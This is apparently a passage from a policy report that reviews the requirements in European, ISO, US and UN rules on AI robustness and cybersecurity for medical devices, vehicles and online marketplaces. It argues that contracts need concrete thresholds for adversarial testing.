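ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a finished European standard that covers much of what the marketplace needs. Developers and operators must design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, prepare and test an incident plan, and log system and user actions. Developers must limit attacks through any interface they offer to customers, for example by restricting the query rate. They must also repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback. The standard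 recommends but does not require analysing the logs, being able to restore a known good state, and hiring independent security testers.

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series reviews ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, and Part 2 explains how to use formal methods, such as the verification tools that calculate bounds through a network. ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), covers threats specific to AI. A national catalogue lists its publication date as 14 October 2026.

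The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. US law requires makers of connected medical devices to plan how they will find and fix vulnerabilities. In a January 2025 draft, the US Food and Drug Administration named data poisoning and model evasion among the threats to devices that use AI. AI in medical devices also comes under Article 15 of the AI Act if it counts as high-risk. However, by August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection and can replace some of the Act's duties.

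Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to vehicles, but the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life and to test their protections. A manufacturer should therefore include false road signs in its risk assessment, although the regulation doesn't prescribe a test that uses them.

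None of the finished rules and standards sets a perturbation budget, a sticker size, a number of attempts or a minimum robust accuracy, so a supplier could claim to follow them after testing against only a weak attack. The marketplace should put its own numbers into the contract and require a new test after every major update. For example, the contract could require that at most 2% of prohibited items go live when an informed attacker has 50 uploads per item.
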